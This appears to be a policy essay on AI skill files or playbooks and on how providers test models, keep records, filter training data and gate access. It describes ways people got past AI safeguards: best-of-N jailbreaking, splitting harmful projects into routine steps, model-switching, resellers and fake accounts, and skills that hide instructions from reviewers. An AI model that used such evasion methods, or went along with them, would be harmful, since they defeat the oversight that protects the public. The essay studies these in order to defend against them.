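One remedy is to test a model with good skill files loaded. OpenAI already describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, longer runs or different software around the model could bring out more ability. The gains from human-written files in SkillsBench suggest that a test without skill files could miss a considerable part of what a model can do.

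But evaluators would have to choose the files carefully. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes advice that skills written for earlier models are "often too prescriptive" for Fable 5, a newer Claude model. An unsuitable file could make a strong model look weak. To avoid the ambiguity in Anthropic's RNA test, evaluators would need to run each model with the files, without them, and preferably also without them but with extra time, which would at least triple the number of runs.

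A larger problem is that a realistic test of a dangerous playbook requires somebody to write one, and if it leaked, the test would cause the harm it was meant to measure. Evaluators can instead use harmless tasks with a similar structure. Turner reports that an outside company did this for GPT-6.2 Astra, simulating a laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. But evaluators can't be sure how well the results apply to the dangerous task.

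OpenAI has already tested what other people might add to a model. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, it trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what an attacker could produce. It kept those versions private and concluded that they did not reach its High threshold. Testing a model with a file loaded would be a similar check but take less work, since it requires no training.

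Developers could also retest models after release, because skill files and the software around a model keep improving while its weights stay the same. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and also publishes regular risk reports covering all its models, most recently in August 2026. Those reports could include new results for older models.

Retesting older models would compete with testing new ones for time and staff. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It found no distinct jump in biological ability. Repeating even an 18-day assessment for every older model would be a lot of work, so developers might retest only when a new file or agent framework produces large gains on ordinary tasks.

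For a model with downloadable weights, retesting may come too late to help much. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't add safeguards to such a model or withdraw access after releasing it. Governments and laboratories could still take a bad result as a warning, but the tests before release matter more.

It would also help to measure how much a playbook helps weaker models. Skill files based on one model's practice have often helped another, so a safety report that covers only the strongest model would miss the possibility that this model writes a file that makes a less protected one dangerous.

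The number of tests grows quickly as models are added. If five models write files and the same five use them, there are 25 pairings, plus five runs without files for comparison. At 60 tasks and three attempts per task, that makes 5,400 runs. Developers could reduce the number by testing only files from the strongest model on the most capable models that people can download. They would also have to decide how much to publish, since attackers could use a table showing which files help which models.

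None of these tests would measure how much the files help people. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift by level of expertise, and measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. They expect specialists to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting rather than entirely new skills. Separate results would show which groups a playbook helps and where they still get stuck. But each group would need enough participants for a meaningful comparison, which would make such trials even more expensive.

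## What records should providers keep?

AI providers can test what a model can do, but they need records of its use to learn what people do with it. They have good reason to keep these records for at least a few weeks, because a playbook's purpose may not be visible in any single session. But the records also contain customers' secrets, and a large store of agents' traces contains know-how that other people would like to have. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their rules since June 2026 to deal with this conflict.

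### What reaches the provider

When an agent on someone's laptop reads a file or runs a command, the software sends the result to the provider, where the model decides what to do next. The provider therefore receives most of the trace over a session.

OpenAI divides the data it stores into abuse monitoring logs, which it uses to enforce its rules, and application state, which a feature needs in order to work. The logs may hold prompts and answers, along with labels from automated classifiers. Application state includes saved conversations and uploaded files, and it can include playbooks. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* describes how members of a business workspace can upload skill files and share them with colleagues.

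Other files stay on the user's machine. For Claude Code, Anthropic says these include standing instructions, skill files, notes that the agent writes for itself, and a transcript of each session with the file contents and command output. The transcripts are unencrypted, so any password the agent reads appears in plain text. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days but keeps the agent's notes. A lesson in the notes can therefore outlast the transcript of the session it came from, and anyone who later doubts the lesson can't check its source.

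The separation isn't complete, because the text of a skill file on a laptop reaches the provider as part of the prompt whenever an agent loads it. Anthropic's Compliance API also lets companies retrieve records of their employees' use. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, transcripts that the Compliance API captures from sessions on employees' own machines are stored for six years unless the employer sets another period.

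### Thirty days, with exceptions

The table gives the main rules for customers who use a model through an API, the interface that connects their own software to it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Deletes them within 30 days | Keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days | Keeps them for 55 days (Gemini API); Google Cloud normally logs only flagged prompts |
| Flagged material | Up to 2 years | Longer if the law or protection from harm requires it | Up to 90 days on Google Cloud |
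| Models with special rules | At least 30 days for Fable and Mythos models | Can withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models | Up to 30 days for designated models on Google Cloud |
| Agents that run on the provider's servers | Until the customer deletes the transcript | Until the customer deletes the agent's data | 7 days for the Deep Research agent |

The 30-day default comes from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and the 55 days from Google's *Additional usage policies*. Consumers have different terms. Anthropic's *Data policies* lists five years for people who let the company train on their chats and 30 days for those who don't. OpenAI keeps signed-in users' chats with its coding agent, Codex, in their accounts until they delete them, then removes the chats from its systems within 30 days.

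Business customers can apply for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers after processing them. Google does this for its Gemini API by clearing the content and identifying details before it writes the log. Providers may still keep some data under these arrangements, however. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, and it also keeps its classifiers' results. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that the company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report.

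Anthropic's zero data retention arrangement does not cover skill files that customers upload to its servers or the transcripts of agents it hosts. The API usually lets customers with the arrangement use these features anyway, but that use falls outside it. The arrangement does cover the memory tool, because the customer stores the memory files. A company with zero data retention may therefore have its playbooks stored at Anthropic even though its prompts are not.

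At OpenAI, a skill file loaded into a hosted workspace disappears when the workspace expires, but agents and saved conversations remain until the customer deletes them, even under zero data retention. Google's Deep Research agent stores prompts and search results for a week. Customers can delete a session sooner but can't turn the storage off, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

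The strictest rule applies to the most capable Claude models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required data from Mythos-class models to be stored for 30 days, even for customers who had zero data retention with older models. Google likewise logs every prompt and answer for up to 30 days when its cloud customers use certain Anthropic and OpenAI models, unless the model's developer approves an exemption.

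### What shows only across sessions

Anthropic introduced the June rule because it can't recognise some attacks one request at a time. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. The attack is plain only when the requests are viewed together, because any one of them might be a clumsy question.

A playbook makes this harder because it divides a project into routine steps. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a procurement operation that used Claude and browser agents to compare prices, process tenders and write to suppliers. Each request looked like ordinary office work, but briefings to the actor's director described the scheme as a way around European trade controls on supplies to Russia. There would have been little reason to stop the supplier requests if each had been judged separately.

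In a similar case from the report, a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps gave Claude instructions for playing invented users, including a fixed sequence of stages for each conversation. These instructions amounted to a playbook, and they read like those of an ordinary role-playing app. According to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any single exchange. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people on apps that the studio advertised as fully human.

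Records can also protect the customer. One extortion group in the report used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the key had belonged to a company with zero data retention, the provider would not have retained the group's data either.

Stored traces could also show who wrote a playbook, which is often unclear from published accounts of misuse. If an agent drafted the file, the trace of that session would show what the person had asked for and which earlier runs the agent drew on.

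Keeping records for 30 days may not be enough for any of this. Anthropic describes one researcher who used Claude for several weeks to plan experiments on bird flu. Another used it to write quarterly progress reports on redesigned toxins and told it to keep the descriptions vague. A provider that deletes records after 30 days would never have two consecutive quarterly reports on file unless it had already flagged the first.

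### The platform that used zero data retention

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a virus that infects people. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to disguise its origin and used a zero data retention service to hide the content. However, its developers worked outside that service when they used Claude to build the platform, getting access through resellers and fake accounts. They referred to the researchers as customers who were sensitive to being blocked. Much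 of what Anthropic knows about the platform presumably comes from those accounts.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had found and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator regained access within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic concludes that safe access to this kind of capability requires evidence of who the user is and "the rudimentary observability provided by data retention."

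The case supports keeping records, though less strongly than it first seems. The classifier still ran under zero data retention and blocked the grant requests. Once Anthropic knew about the platform, it mainly struggled to keep the operator out, and longer storage would not have solved that. Records would have helped with the requests the classifier let through, by showing whether dozens of scientists' separate questions added up to something dangerous. They might not have, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its biological cases intended harm.

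The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of what it calls adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for misuse. A provider needs records to make such a search, and it has to examine a good deal of harmless work to find the few projects that deserve attention.

### Secrets, contracts and the law

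According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the June rule kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the new models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

The GDPR and American rules on health records don't always require companies to delete data immediately. The GDPR lets a company store personal data for a legitimate purpose, but for no longer than the purpose requires. Anthropic's arrangement for American health records can rely on encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate deletion.

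Contracts and professional duties may be the harder limits. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports feedback from more than 100 businesses. They said that adding another firm that holds their data meant notifying all of their own customers and updating contracts. Only people with the right clearance may see some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, so the businesses wanted their own staff to review anything an automated system flagged.

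Anthropic gave way on 1 September, when it announced a replacement scheme, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Until the scheme is ready for them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Some companies can therefore use these models without the records that Anthropic had called necessary in June. The added risk is probably small if these are established businesses that Anthropic knows well, but the concession shows how much commercial pressure there is against keeping records.

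### The archive as a store of know-how

Even a lawful archive of traces is a risk, because traces can be turned into playbooks. A provider with customers in engineering, finance and biology receives traces of expert work from all of them, including know-how that nobody has written down. Someone who stole a month of these records would learn far more than they could from one company's files.

Anthropic reports that resellers of access to its models often save exchanges without users' knowledge, and that other AI developers buy the transcripts as training material.

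The provider could also train models on the archive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise not to train on business customers' data without permission. Anthropic trains on consumers' chats if they allow it, and Google invites developers to share their logs to help improve its models (*Data logging and sharing*). Know-how that a model learns this way stays in its weights after the provider deletes the original chat.

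Longer storage of flagged cases makes the most sensitive part of the archive larger. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider flags 1% of its traffic and keeps it for two years (730 days), and deletes everything else after 30 days. Measured in days of full traffic, the archive holds

0.99 × 30 + 0.01 × 730 = 29.7 + 7.3 = 37

The flagged 1% of traffic makes up about a fifth of the archive (7.3 / 37), and a thief looking for dangerous know-how would want that part most. Much of it would be of little use, since some flags are false alarms and refused requests contain no answers. But it would also include requests that a model answered before anyone noticed them.

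Providers can limit who reads the archive. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations it keeps under the June rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in particular circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and every access leaves an entry in a log they can't alter. These controls protect customers from curious employees, but they protect less well against an attacker who bypasses them.

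When a provider deletes a transcript, an unencrypted copy remains on the user's machine for as long as the user's settings allow. Cisco Talos studied attackers who exposed their own transcripts by mistake, and companies can do the same.

### Keeping fewer records, or letting the customer hold them

Of the three companies, Google keeps the least by default from business customers of its cloud service. For most of its own models, Google logs a prompt only after an automated check finds something suspicious, and it exempts customers who have a master agreement with the company. This protects ordinary customers well, but when a check flags a request, Google may no longer have the earlier requests that would explain it. Anthropic usually keeps everything for 30 days and flagged cases for up to two years, so it still has the earlier requests if the flag comes within 30 days of them.

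Another approach is to store the records with the customer and let the provider's software analyse them there. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards both use automated systems to look for patterns across many interactions, and the customer can keep the content on infrastructure it controls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies in August, but Anthropic announced its scheme less than two weeks later.

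OpenAI and Anthropic describe handling alerts differently. OpenAI's system sends the customer the full alert but sends OpenAI only the type of activity and its severity, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic sends its flags to the customer, whose staff then handle them.

Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank whose access key has been stolen, because the bank wants to know and has people who can investigate. It would work much less well for the research platform, because alerts would go to the people hiding the work. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting eligibility and continuing to run its real-time classifiers on all traffic. Even so, customer-held records seem safe enough mainly for organisations whose identity and business the provider has checked. For an unknown reseller, the provider needs either its own records or a signal that the customer can't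 suppress.

OpenAI's arrangement has the opposite problem. If the provider sees only a category and a severity, it may suspend a vaccine laboratory without being able to read the flagged work. The laboratory can appeal by sharing the relevant material, but it then gives up some of the privacy it was promised.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals among the unsolved problems, along with security incidents, software updates and the question of which parts of the system people have to trust. The technical tools include confidential computing, in which hardware shields data from the machine's operator while a program works on it, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software the machine is running. These tools can show that only an approved program read the data, but not that the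 program reached the right conclusion.

### Looking for patterns without reading chats

A provider can also keep limited records instead of the text, such as the classifier results that Anthropic retains under zero data retention. If one account received a hundred borderline labels in a week, the provider would have reason to look more closely, even though it no longer had the prompts.

Google uses a more detailed method for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), the one model it currently places under its rules for "Google Frontier Models." Along with storing logs in the customer's own environment for up to 30 days, it turns them into "anonymized shingles" and analyses patterns of use. Google gives no details, but in computer science a shingle is usually a short run of consecutive words. Software can measure how similar two texts are by comparing their shingles:

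J = shingles in both texts / different shingles in either text

For example, "read the file before editing it" and "always read the file before editing" each contain four three-word shingles. Three appear in both sentences, out of five different shingles in total, so J is 3 / 5, or 0.6. The software can replace each shingle with a code before comparing them, so nobody has to read the sentences.

This kind of comparison should work well for playbooks, because an agent loads the same text repeatedly. For example, matching shingles could connect the sessions in which an influence operation reused its doctrine files, even across different accounts. But many harmless businesses also reuse a template hundreds of times, so a match shows only that the sessions are related. The method would also miss a careful person who works alone and never repeats a text. It is also not perfectly private, because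 anyone who has the codes and a particular document can check whether a customer has used that document.

### Models that no provider can see

None of these rules covers an open-weight model that someone downloads and runs on their own computers, because no provider receives prompts to keep, flag or analyse. A company that hosts such a model for others could keep records, but its customers could move to their own machines. Investigators would then have to rely on seized computers or on files that careless operators leave exposed.

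Playbooks make this gap more important, because someone could have a closely monitored model write one and then load it into a private model. The provider would have records of the playbook being written, kept for a month or so, but none of its later use. The research platform's developers had already built a similar switch between providers, using another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies affected, which helps when each of them has records to search, but nobody can search this way for the use of a model running on a private computer.

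## What should providers filter or withhold?

The evidence best supports strict filters on a narrow range of biology that could be used to cause a catastrophe, and access for verified users to the much larger body of work that could help or harm. Providers can filter what a model learns, block some requests, and hide the model's reasoning, while registries can screen skill files. None of these measures works well against a playbook whose steps all look ordinary, and strict filters also hinder scientists and security staff.

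### Removing knowledge before training

Most safeguards disappear when someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with a little fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts). If the model never learned the dangerous material, though, an attacker has to teach the model that material from scratch.

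O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered text. Their stronger filter discarded documents with at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which removed about 8% of the documents. They then asked the models about fairly harmless biology that stands in for the dangerous kind. When the questions did not list the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

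It is still not much of a financial obstacle. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for such an attack would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had already argued that good training text may be harder to get than computing time. The harmless stand-in questions and texts they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

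The data is less of an obstacle for specialised biological models, because public databases already hold many of the sequences. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Filtering therefore worked, and worked better in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and this cost only about $80 in computing time even for the largest model.

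Better filters could make dangerous knowledge harder to get from a model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to cutting the computing about thirtyfold. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training that pushes a model away from the subject. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Both results come from models with fewer than 2 billion weights, and neither concerns weapons, so the size of the effect in a leading model is uncertain.

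Anthropic's published test is closer to the real aim, but its effect was small. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about harmful subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. They report this as a 33% reduction, because they measure it against the model's lead over guessing:

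(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The filtered model showed no significant loss in harmless subjects at that setting. Stricter settings mainly reduced its performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, which legitimate scientists in these fields need most. Choosing a filter was also harder than expected, because the classifier that did best on invented test documents made the results worse when Chen and colleagues added it to their filter for real training text.

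It is hard to tell how much of this research developers use. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that the large companies could afford thorough filtering but were "incredibly secretive" about whether they did it.

### A filtered model can still follow a playbook

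A playbook can supply the knowledge that a filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models 1,000 questions on the filtered subject, once alone and once with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles how a model processes a forbidden subject, and models with this safeguard struggled even when given the passage. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together.

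Finding an answer in a short passage is much easier than carrying out a long procedure, so this test doesn't show that a filtered model could use a whole playbook. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document can read it without a model. This is less reassuring for an agent than for a chatbot that only repeats the document, because an agent might carry out instructions that its user could read but not follow.

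Filtering also works better for some kinds of know-how than for others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text. By the same reasoning, filtering should do little against the fraud and propaganda playbooks found so far, because the skills in them are mostly ordinary programming and marketing. A developer could hardly remove those skills and still have a useful model.

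### Blocking requests and answers

Classifiers can block a request regardless of how the model acquired its knowledge. Of the five biological cases that Anthropic described in September 2026, the bird flu project is the best evidence that blocking helps. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher's thousands of messages all went to two of the company's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged these models' help to be limited and mostly clerical.

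Confining someone to other models achieves less if the provider's weakest models improve or a rival offers a strong model with looser rules. Anthropic saw attackers switch models in another field, when the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities. Zhipu turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker.

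In three other cases, the classifiers did not block the work. In one, a customer of an account that resold access to Claude had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application proposed studying how certain viruses evade the immune system, with the stated aim of weakening them. Anthropic notes that the same findings would be just as useful to someone who wanted to preserve or enhance the viruses' ability to evade the immune system.

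The other two cases involved toxins. One researcher compiled an atlas of venom components and built a system for optimising them, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned several toxins for a national research programme. Anthropic says the classifier left both projects largely alone "by design." It is meant to keep novices from learning to make known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these were experts working on new compounds that might become medicines.

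The classifier therefore guards against the danger in Anthropic's lower threshold, which is significant help for people with basic training, but it guards much less against the danger in the upper one. Expanding it to cover all toxin research would have stopped both projects and much drug development. Since Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has taken a step in that direction by restricting a wide range of biological queries that could serve either purpose.

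### Why ordinary steps are hard to classify

A classifier has to infer from a request whether the project behind it is harmful. Bayes' rule gives the most that any single step can reveal:

odds of harm after seeing the step = odds before × (how common the step is in harmful projects / how common it is in harmless ones)

Suppose one biology project is harmful for every 10,000 that are harmless, and a certain step is ten times as common in the harmful ones. A request for help with that step raises the odds of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A provider that blocked such requests would turn away about a thousand legitimate projects for each harmful one. If a project includes four such steps, and they are independent, together they raise the odds to even. But a classifier that scores each request separately would still put the odds for each at 1 in 1,000.

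A skill file can make a request easier to classify because it puts many of the steps in one place. Providers should therefore classify a request together with any skill file the agent has loaded, especially since *HarmfulSkillBench* found that agents refuse less often when they have loaded one.

However, reading the whole procedure helps only if harmful projects combine the steps differently from harmless ones, and in biology they often don't. A laboratory developing a vaccine may do nearly everything a weapons programme would do, in the same order. The ratio is then close to 1 for the full sequence as well as for each step, so even a perfect reader of the playbook would learn almost nothing about its owner's intentions. For the same reason, more text would not have settled the toxin cases, but evidence about who the researchers were and who they worked for might have.

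### What registry scanners look for

Registries could stop some playbooks before anyone loads them, but their scanners mostly look for malicious skills, which attack the person who installs them. A harmful skill, meant for use against other people, can pass all of these checks.

*ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, compares the three scanners that ClawHub ran on 67,453 skill files in May 2026. The first, VirusTotal, passes the files to about 70 antivirus programs and reputation services. The second searches for risky patterns, such as code that reads passwords. The third, Nvidia's SkillSpector, uses a language model and fixed rules to judge whether a skill asks for too much access or could send data where it shouldn't go.

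The scanners rarely agreed on which files to flag. Any two overlapped on at most 10.4% of the files that either had flagged. All three flagged only 468 files, or 0.69% of the total, and 81.9% of flagged files were flagged by just one scanner. Koc and colleagues, who work for Nvidia and the foundation behind ClawHub, argue that the scanners differ because they do different jobs. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 files that the registry judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. Among the 25,504 files judged merely suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3%.

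The explanation is convincing but incomplete, and it implies that a registry would miss some problems if it dropped any of the scanners. But the registry's own verdicts came from a language model that saw the scanners' results, so we can't use them to determine which scanner was right. None of the three scanners is designed to judge whether the site should host a clearly written guide to fraud that contains no code and doesn't request passwords.

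In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction when testing detectors. They call a skill malicious if its author meant to compromise its user, and they count it as a mistake when a detector treats a safety policy violation as malicious behaviour. By that standard, the best detector in use at a public registry missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of benign ones. A community-built detector missed 7.0% but wrongly flagged 6.3%.

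A false alarm rate of 17.8% is a serious problem on a site where malicious files are rare. If the 206 verdicts on ClawHub were correct and this detector performed there as it did in the test, it would catch about 196 malicious files and wrongly flag about 12,000 others, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right. Users who see that many warnings will probably learn to ignore them. SkillSpector already advises against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub files that Yang and colleagues checked.

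Yang and colleagues found no scanner at the registries SkillsMP, which lists more than four million skill files, and Skills.Rest, one of the two sites that *HarmfulSkillBench* surveyed. Scanning also gives publishers a reason to hide instructions, a practice named in the title of VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026).

A registry could add a separate check for harmful skills, like the small language model in *HarmfulSkillBench*, but people would need to review the results before removing anything, because about a quarter of that model's warnings were wrong. The registry would also need a policy on security tools, since a guide to breaking into networks can help both criminals and companies testing their own defences.

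### Hidden reasoning and copied models

A provider also has to decide how much of a model's reasoning to show. Anthropic now gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning and encrypts the original, mainly to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Detailed reasoning is especially useful for distillation because the second model can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

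Anthropic has attributed unauthorised distillation campaigns since February 2026 to seven Chinese developers and gives figures for five of them. The daily averages below are the totals divided by the number of days.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
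| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Not all of these exchanges became training examples. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its own to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to object to competitors copying its models, whatever the effect on safety.

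The safety argument rests on a finding from Anthropic's own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures or experimental details, so readers can't judge how large the effect is. The original model's safeguards don't carry over to the second model. One plausible explanation for the effect is that the second model already has many relevant facts from its own training and acquires the general reasoning needed to use them.

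If the finding holds up, blocking dangerous subjects is not enough to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. A developer could train a model only on copied exchanges about programming and logic, all of which a biology classifier would rightly allow, and still make the model more useful for biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtering out one subject did keep a model ignorant of it. Both results can be true if filters can remove facts but not the ability to reason about facts from another source, such as a playbook.

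Some developers buy transcripts instead of collecting them. Anthropic found that SenseTime's distillation pipeline included exchanges from data vendors, which got them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax ran an access service through a shell company, apparently to collect exchanges for training. When a customer's agent does skilled work, the transcript is a trace of that work, and the buyer may learn the customer's methods along with the model's.

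Hiding the reasoning protects only part of the know-how in a trace. The commands, results and corrections stay visible because the user needs them, and a user can also ask the agent to write a playbook. Replacing the reasoning with a summary also leaves honest users with less evidence when they check why an agent made a mistake.

### Access for verified users

If a provider can't tell a request's purpose from its text, it needs to know who is asking. Anthropic concludes from its biological cases that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Filters would still cover the most dangerous content for everyone else.

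O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without dangerous knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for a trusted user. This design would rely on a weakness they found in their filters, that a filtered model can still use text it is given. A provider could store sensitive skill files in the same way and withdraw a user's access to one without retraining the model. This works only while the model stays on the provider's servers.

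Some cybersecurity companies already have special access. SpecterOps (2026), which tests clients' defences by attacking them, announced in November that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would use OpenAI's cyber models for authorised testing. Authorisation is easier to define in cybersecurity than in biology because a network's owner can give written permission for a test.

Verifying users' credentials may not prevent misuse. The people in Anthropic's biological cases were working scientists, and the bird flu researcher was affiliated with a credible institution. A programme that asked only for a university post and a publication record might have admitted several of them, if they had lived in countries that Anthropic serves. Verified scientists may also not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers,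 most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive.

Trusted access can also be unfair to capable people who lack the right credentials. Independent researchers, students and small laboratories have fewer ways to prove who they are, and scientists in unsupported countries can't apply at all, even for ordinary civilian science. A provider could reduce the burden by requiring verification only for the narrow range of work that its classifiers would otherwise block, and by answering applications before scientists whose requests were blocked give up or switch to a less careful provider.

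### Defenders share playbooks too

Security specialists raise a stronger objection to withholding know-how, which is that defenders need it as much as attackers do. In September 2026, SpecterOps released an open library of skill files for security research, which Hopper (2026) introduced in *Demystifying Agent Tradecraft*. Anyone can download the files, which include instructions for operating software that specialists use to simulate attacks.

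Outflank's *Red Team AI Skills* (2026), written by one of the contributors, explains that a library was needed because agents can't easily use the many articles, talks and tools that specialists already publish about attack methods. Skill files make the expertise reusable, so testers can automate routine work and spend their time on weaknesses particular to a client. Outflank does not expect the files to replace the tester, and it invites others to correct them and add unusual cases.

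*Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense* (Frank, 2026) makes the broader argument that weaknesses in computer systems exist whether or not anyone writes about them, and that people who can examine and reproduce an attack build better defences against it. Attackers also already have playbooks of their own, which strengthens the defenders' case.

Criminals can also download the SpecterOps library and benefit from having scattered expertise in a form that agents can use. Nobody has measured whether they or defenders gain more. SpecterOps and Outflank sell services and tools to defenders, so they benefit from the attention. Outflank plans to keep the skill files for its own evasive tools in a private collection.

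The case for openness is stronger for software than for biology. Once defenders know about a flaw in a program, they can often fix it within days or weeks and distribute the fix everywhere. A vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. A playbook that exposes a common mistake in network settings may therefore do more good than harm, while the same openness about a dangerous pathogen probably would not.

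### What to leave out when publishing

Researchers and providers have good reasons to publish traces, skill files and accounts of misuse, but they have to decide how much detail to include. Their practice varies with the danger. In its biological cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could put them at risk. It also says it withheld the specific biological agents and techniques, though the report identifies the kinds of virus in three cases. In its hacking cases, it published web domains and network addresses so that others could block them. For the fake dating apps, it sent the publishers' identities directly to Apple and Google.

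O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but not the text that their filter had removed, which would have been convenient for anyone who wanted to undo the filter. OpenAI also keeps its tacit knowledge questions private. Koc and colleagues published the contents of skill files after replacing 387 strings that looked like passwords or access keys and checking that no working ones remained.

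That kind of redaction is enough for many malicious skills, which mainly endanger people who install them unknowingly, and researchers need examples to build better detectors. Harmful skills need stricter limits because the instructions themselves are dangerous. Researchers can publish the category, number of files and test results for these skills, and share the files only with people who have a reason to study them.

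The most important things to remove from a playbook for dangerous work are the pitfalls and their fixes, because a capable reader is least likely to guess them. Deleting a pathogen's name but keeping the advice on why attempts fail would leave the more valuable information in place. Traces need the same care, because the useful lesson may be in a failed attempt and its correction. A researcher who publishes traces of sensitive work should therefore remove the errors and corrections as well as the final answer, along with any customer data and passwords the agent read.

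Threat reports can describe what a file was for, how the attacker used it and who seems to have written it, without printing its text. The Canadian laser scientist's rule for journal articles was to prove the work was done without letting anyone repeat it, and that is a sensible standard for misuse reports too. Outsiders can't check the provider's conclusions from such a report, so providers should give the full evidence to a few independent investigators who can check them.
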